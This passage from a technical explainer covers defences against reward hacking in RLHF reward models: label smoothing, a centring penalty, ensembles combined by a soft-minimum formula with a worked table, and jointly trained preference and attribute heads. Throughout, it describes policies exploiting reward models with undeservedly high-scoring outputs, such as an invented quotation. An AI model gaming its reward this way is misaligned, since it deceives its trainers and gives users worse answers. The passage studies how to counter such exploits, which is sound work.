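−0.95 log sigmoid(d) − 0.05 log sigmoid(−d) + 0.001 × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²,

where d is the preferred output's lead. The first two terms are label smoothing, the same adjustment that cDPO makes, here with a 5% chance that each label is wrong. The best lead for a unanimous preference is then log 19, or about 2.9.

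The last term is a centring penalty, which pulls the average of the two rewards towards zero. It adds 0.144 to the loss for rewards of 7 and 5, but nothing for rewards of 1 and −1. If the rewards can move freely, the penalty doesn't change the lead that minimises the loss, so it has no effect on best-of-n or on the optimal policy under a KL penalty. It makes scores easier to combine or compare with a threshold, but it pulls a pair of excellent answers towards the same average as a pair of terrible ones.

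Both terms act only on outputs in the training pairs, as does the squared penalty in Fu and colleagues' experiment. With their coefficient of 0.005, that penalty would limit the lead in a unanimous pair to about 3.9, but the policy's win rate still fell to 0%. Limiting the rewards of the training outputs evidently did not stop the policy from finding other outputs with undeservedly high scores.

### Combining several reward models

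An ensemble is a set of reward models, usually trained on the same preferences with different random seeds or different parts of the data. An exploit that raises one model's score may not raise the others', so a cautious combination can reduce its reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ways of combining the scores from one formula:

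−β log(average of exp(−r/β) over the reward models),

where β is the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty. For large β, the formula approaches the mean score, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. It is the same soft version of a maximum that links the likelihood loss to the perceptron loss, with the sign reversed and the average taken over reward models instead of outputs.

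Suppose three reward models score the preferred output 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and score F 5, 1 and 0.

| Combined score | Preferred output | F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Full formula, β = 1 | 1.92 | 0.78 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.92 | −0.33 |
| Lowest score | 1.50 | 0 |

The mean leaves the two outputs tied, while the other three rules rank the preferred output higher. But if all three models had scored F at 5, every rule would give it 5. Reward models trained on the same comparisons often share such errors, so ensembles in earlier studies slowed exploitation but didn't prevent it.

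Subtracting uncertainty also mostly added noise to the reward on ordinary outputs, where Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and quality. In their experiments on human preference data, both the mean of an ensemble and the mean minus its standard deviation gave less stable training than adding the attack outputs to the comparisons. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring by the number of models, though averaging the models' weights, as in Fu and colleagues' comparison, reduces the scoring compute to that of a single model.

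Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network on two kinds of label. One scalar head learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second head learns to predict ratings for separate attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, with a squared-error loss. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, so both affect the layers the heads share. The idea is that an output must do well on several attributes to score highly, which leaves fewer shortcuts for a policy to exploit.

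The researchers tested this on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. Averaging two separately trained models, one for each kind of label, did worse in best-of-n than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because the attribute model was weak. The jointly trained model had higher gold scores than all the alternatives in best-of-n with up to 405 draws and in PPO. Its Bradley-Terry head did about as well alone as the average of both heads, so a developer can use the attribute ratings during training, then ignore that head and score with a single pass through one network.

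Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average predicted attribute score is at least c times the Bradley-Terry score, minus a constant ε. This guarantee is weak because the theorem assumes that the hidden state has a limited size, so some large enough ε always satisfies the inequality, whatever the two heads have learned. The bound also concerns only predicted attributes, and the two heads share a network, so a text that misleads that network can raise both scores at once. The policy can also still use exploits that affect no rated attribute, such as inventing a quotation when the ratings cover only tone and length.
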